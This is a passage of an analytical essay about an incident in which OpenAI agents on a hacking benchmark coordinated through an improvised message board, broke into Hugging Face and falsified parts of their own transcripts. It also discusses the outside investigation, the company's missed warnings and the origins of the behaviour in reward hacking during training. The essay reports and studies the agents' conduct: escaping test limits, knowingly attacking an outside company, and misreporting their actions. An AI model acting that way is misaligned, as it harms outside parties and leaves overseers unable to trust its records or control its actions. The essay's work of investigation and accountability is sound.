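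OpenAI had a fuller record, including the agents' chains of thought, and let outsiders examine much of it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their final data consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

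The investigators started with less complete data. By the end of their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack and found only three of those agents in this set. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then selected transcripts solely by whether the agent had interacted with the board, and supplied about 1,200, some of which overlapped with the first set. It was not until they had this larger set that the investigators discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

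To check the final set, Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent trace 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and probably the right agent for another six. They conclude that the agents in their data wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because if the true figure were 95%, about 4% of such samples would still have 99 or more matches. Some transcripts also have gaps, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

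Some of the remaining records are unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had made the record of a command or its output differ from what happened. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this, but they might have missed more skilful attempts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts unless graders and monitors use a different record, and neither report explains whether they do. Hugging Face's logs are a useful check, because an agent would have had to alter both companies' records consistently to hide an action.

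Other disagreements are easier to resolve. OpenAI dates the first entry on the message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while the investigators date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. Both may be right, because the agent that founded the main board discovered that it could create entries and then, about seven hours later, used one to ask for help.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, since many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and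 the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

PHASEONE, a word that appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name, but the investigators themselves thought it referred to a phase of a large project until their third visit. The agent that founded the board had taken the name from its task, and a later agent with the same task adopted a version of it. While it was active, the later agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

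The word referred to a single agent that gave many others their work. Misreading it as a phase suggested that the whole group was following a plan. The correction affects how to try to prevent a similar incident, because monitoring for agents that direct many others might have exposed this one.

### What the agents were looking for

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had sought the test answers in Hugging Face's production database. Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation on 29 July, quoting Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

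Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion in August. They think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, because within hours of setting up the board the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the target. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped records stored at Hugging Face would help them fool this check.

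The agents attacked another company to get round such a check, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't have one. An agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

The investigators had an AI agent classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
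|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The difference between 97 and 89 is too small to establish a main motive. When the AI had to choose one motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and the two categories overlap, because another agent's transcript might reveal how the scorer worked.

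The better argument for their conclusion is that stolen answers would have been of little use to most of these agents. They could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. But OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The files the agents took don't settle the disagreement, because they included private data from CyberGym, a similar benchmark, which could have helped with either aim.

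Impossible tasks probably explain why so many agents looked for a way to cheat. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If the developers' estimate is right, models must have got correct answers to some of the impossible tasks without using that flaw. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the unsolved 22%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

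The agents were wrong about the scoring, but many knew that Hugging Face was off limits. In the terms of model forensics, the intrusion was therefore misalignment rather than a mistake about permission. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" and then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another declined to take part because the activity was malicious. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed this as social engineering. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so.

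This evidence comes mostly from chains of thought, which deserve more weight here than in a short multiple-choice test because the agents had to plan over several days. The investigators also found no sign that the agents had manipulated their chains of thought to fool the scorer, although the agents worked hard to falsify their recorded actions.

Still, the agents' reasons are less well established than their actions. Nobody has reported rerunning the main model with solvable tasks, or with an accurate description of the scorer, to see whether it would still attack. OpenAI did find that using its production software and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It calls these experiments preliminary and does not say which model it tested. The result suggests that the agents' instructions and tools mattered a great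 deal, but it does not explain why the main model behaved as it did without the production safeguards.

### The locked model and its training

Little is known about the computation behind the decision to attack, and neither report traces that decision through the model's internal activity. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also stopped the experiments that would have shown most about its behaviour. Researchers could still attempt to trace the decision, because OpenAI has put the weights in restricted storage rather than destroying them.

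More is known about the origin, though nearly all of it comes from OpenAI. The outside investigation did not cover training, and OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from the published version. OpenAI traces the relevant habits to May 2026. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to get internet access through the package server and failed. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. By 13 May other agents were finding such notes, which over time grew into a message board.

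OpenAI also found that training had rewarded this sort of behaviour, a case of reward hacking. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the library, copied the answer and received a reward. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data without permission, rose sharply.

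OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It believes that agents learned to cooperate through an official tool and then began to do so through unapproved channels. This is plausible, because cooperation had earned rewards in both settings. As with the goblins, though, OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the suspected causes. It measured the trends by reviewing chains of thought after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and no outsider has checked the results.

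The company calls the incident an outlier that needed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between the models. Its own timeline makes this combination look less rare. Impossible tasks had already led agents to set up a message board in May. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym test took administrative control of the package server and used it to exchange messages. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents at other companies.

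### Whether blaming the AI excuses the company

Saying "the AI did it" correctly identifies the source, but it can make the incident sound like something nobody at OpenAI could have prevented. People at OpenAI decided to run the test without its usual safeguards, let some agents work for days, and give thousands of them access to the same server.

They also had warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own timeline includes these:

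- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test that was using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the server, responders found that someone or something had taken administrative control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the known vulnerability, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

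Agents reached the internet again within about a day. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, but if it is right, the company could have prevented the attack by reading what the agents wrote.

Investigators also have good reason to include the agents' behaviour in their account. If they described the incident only as a failure of network security, the obvious remedy would be a better barrier. They would miss that the agents recognised the limits of their task and went beyond them, and that training had probably encouraged this. A model with the same tendencies might find a way through the next barrier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges both problems, calling the models' actions misaligned and mentioning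 the reduced safeguards.

Describing what the agents did doesn't have to reduce OpenAI's share of the blame. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment involving a negligent developer, participants gave high causal ratings to both the AI and the developer. A description becomes misleading when the agents are the subject of every sentence and the people who launched them are never mentioned. A more accurate description is that OpenAI ran agents with reduced safeguards after several warnings, and that the agents knowingly attacked a company outside their task.

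There is also a risk of blaming the wrong people within OpenAI. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June are the obvious people to blame, but they were dealing with a benchmark in which agents are supposed to hack things. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the message board. The company is now writing rules for when staff should escalate such behaviour, and says it is still reviewing its response.

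### What the investigators were not allowed to ask

The terms of the outside investigation affect what anyone can conclude about blame. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had asked for the question about the benchmark. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or how well the company responded. So almost all the independent evidence is about the agents, and OpenAI is the source of the evidence about its own conduct.

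The investigation also covered a narrow range of dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. They saw one transcript from 26 June and relied on OpenAI's word that nothing critical to the incident happened between that date and 6 July. Both periods exclude the message boards of May and the agents' further attacks on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

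OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' public report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from chains of thought, although their private report to the company contained more than 100, and they had to paraphrase the others. They took no payment but accepted what they estimate was about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

A fair objection is that a company under investigation should not choose the questions, the dates and the deletions. The investigators acknowledge part of this problem. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and deletions. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except in the places they mark. They think this kind of early access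 sets a strong precedent.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did not use its control to protect its own version of events. It invited the investigators back twice, supplied the larger dataset after they pointed out gaps in the first one, and let them publish a conclusion about the motive that contradicts its own report. But the terms depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and another company could offer the same terms and provide only the first 285 transcripts.

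METR had described what a fuller investigation could cover on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones in that proposal. Three others were left out:

- Was the behaviour part of a wider pattern of similar incidents?
- Would the agents have done something more harmful in other circumstances?
- How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could developers correct it?

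Answering each of these questions requires evidence the investigators did not have. To look for a pattern, they would need transcripts from other tests and from ordinary use, including ones where nobody had noticed a problem. To find out whether the agents would have gone further, they would have to run the main model in simulated situations with more at stake. OpenAI could allow this in a secure environment without connecting the model to anything real. For the third question, they would need the training tasks and rewards, and ideally a smaller model trained with and without the suspected causes. Developers treat much of this as a trade secret, and OpenAI said it made many of the deletions to protect its intellectual property.
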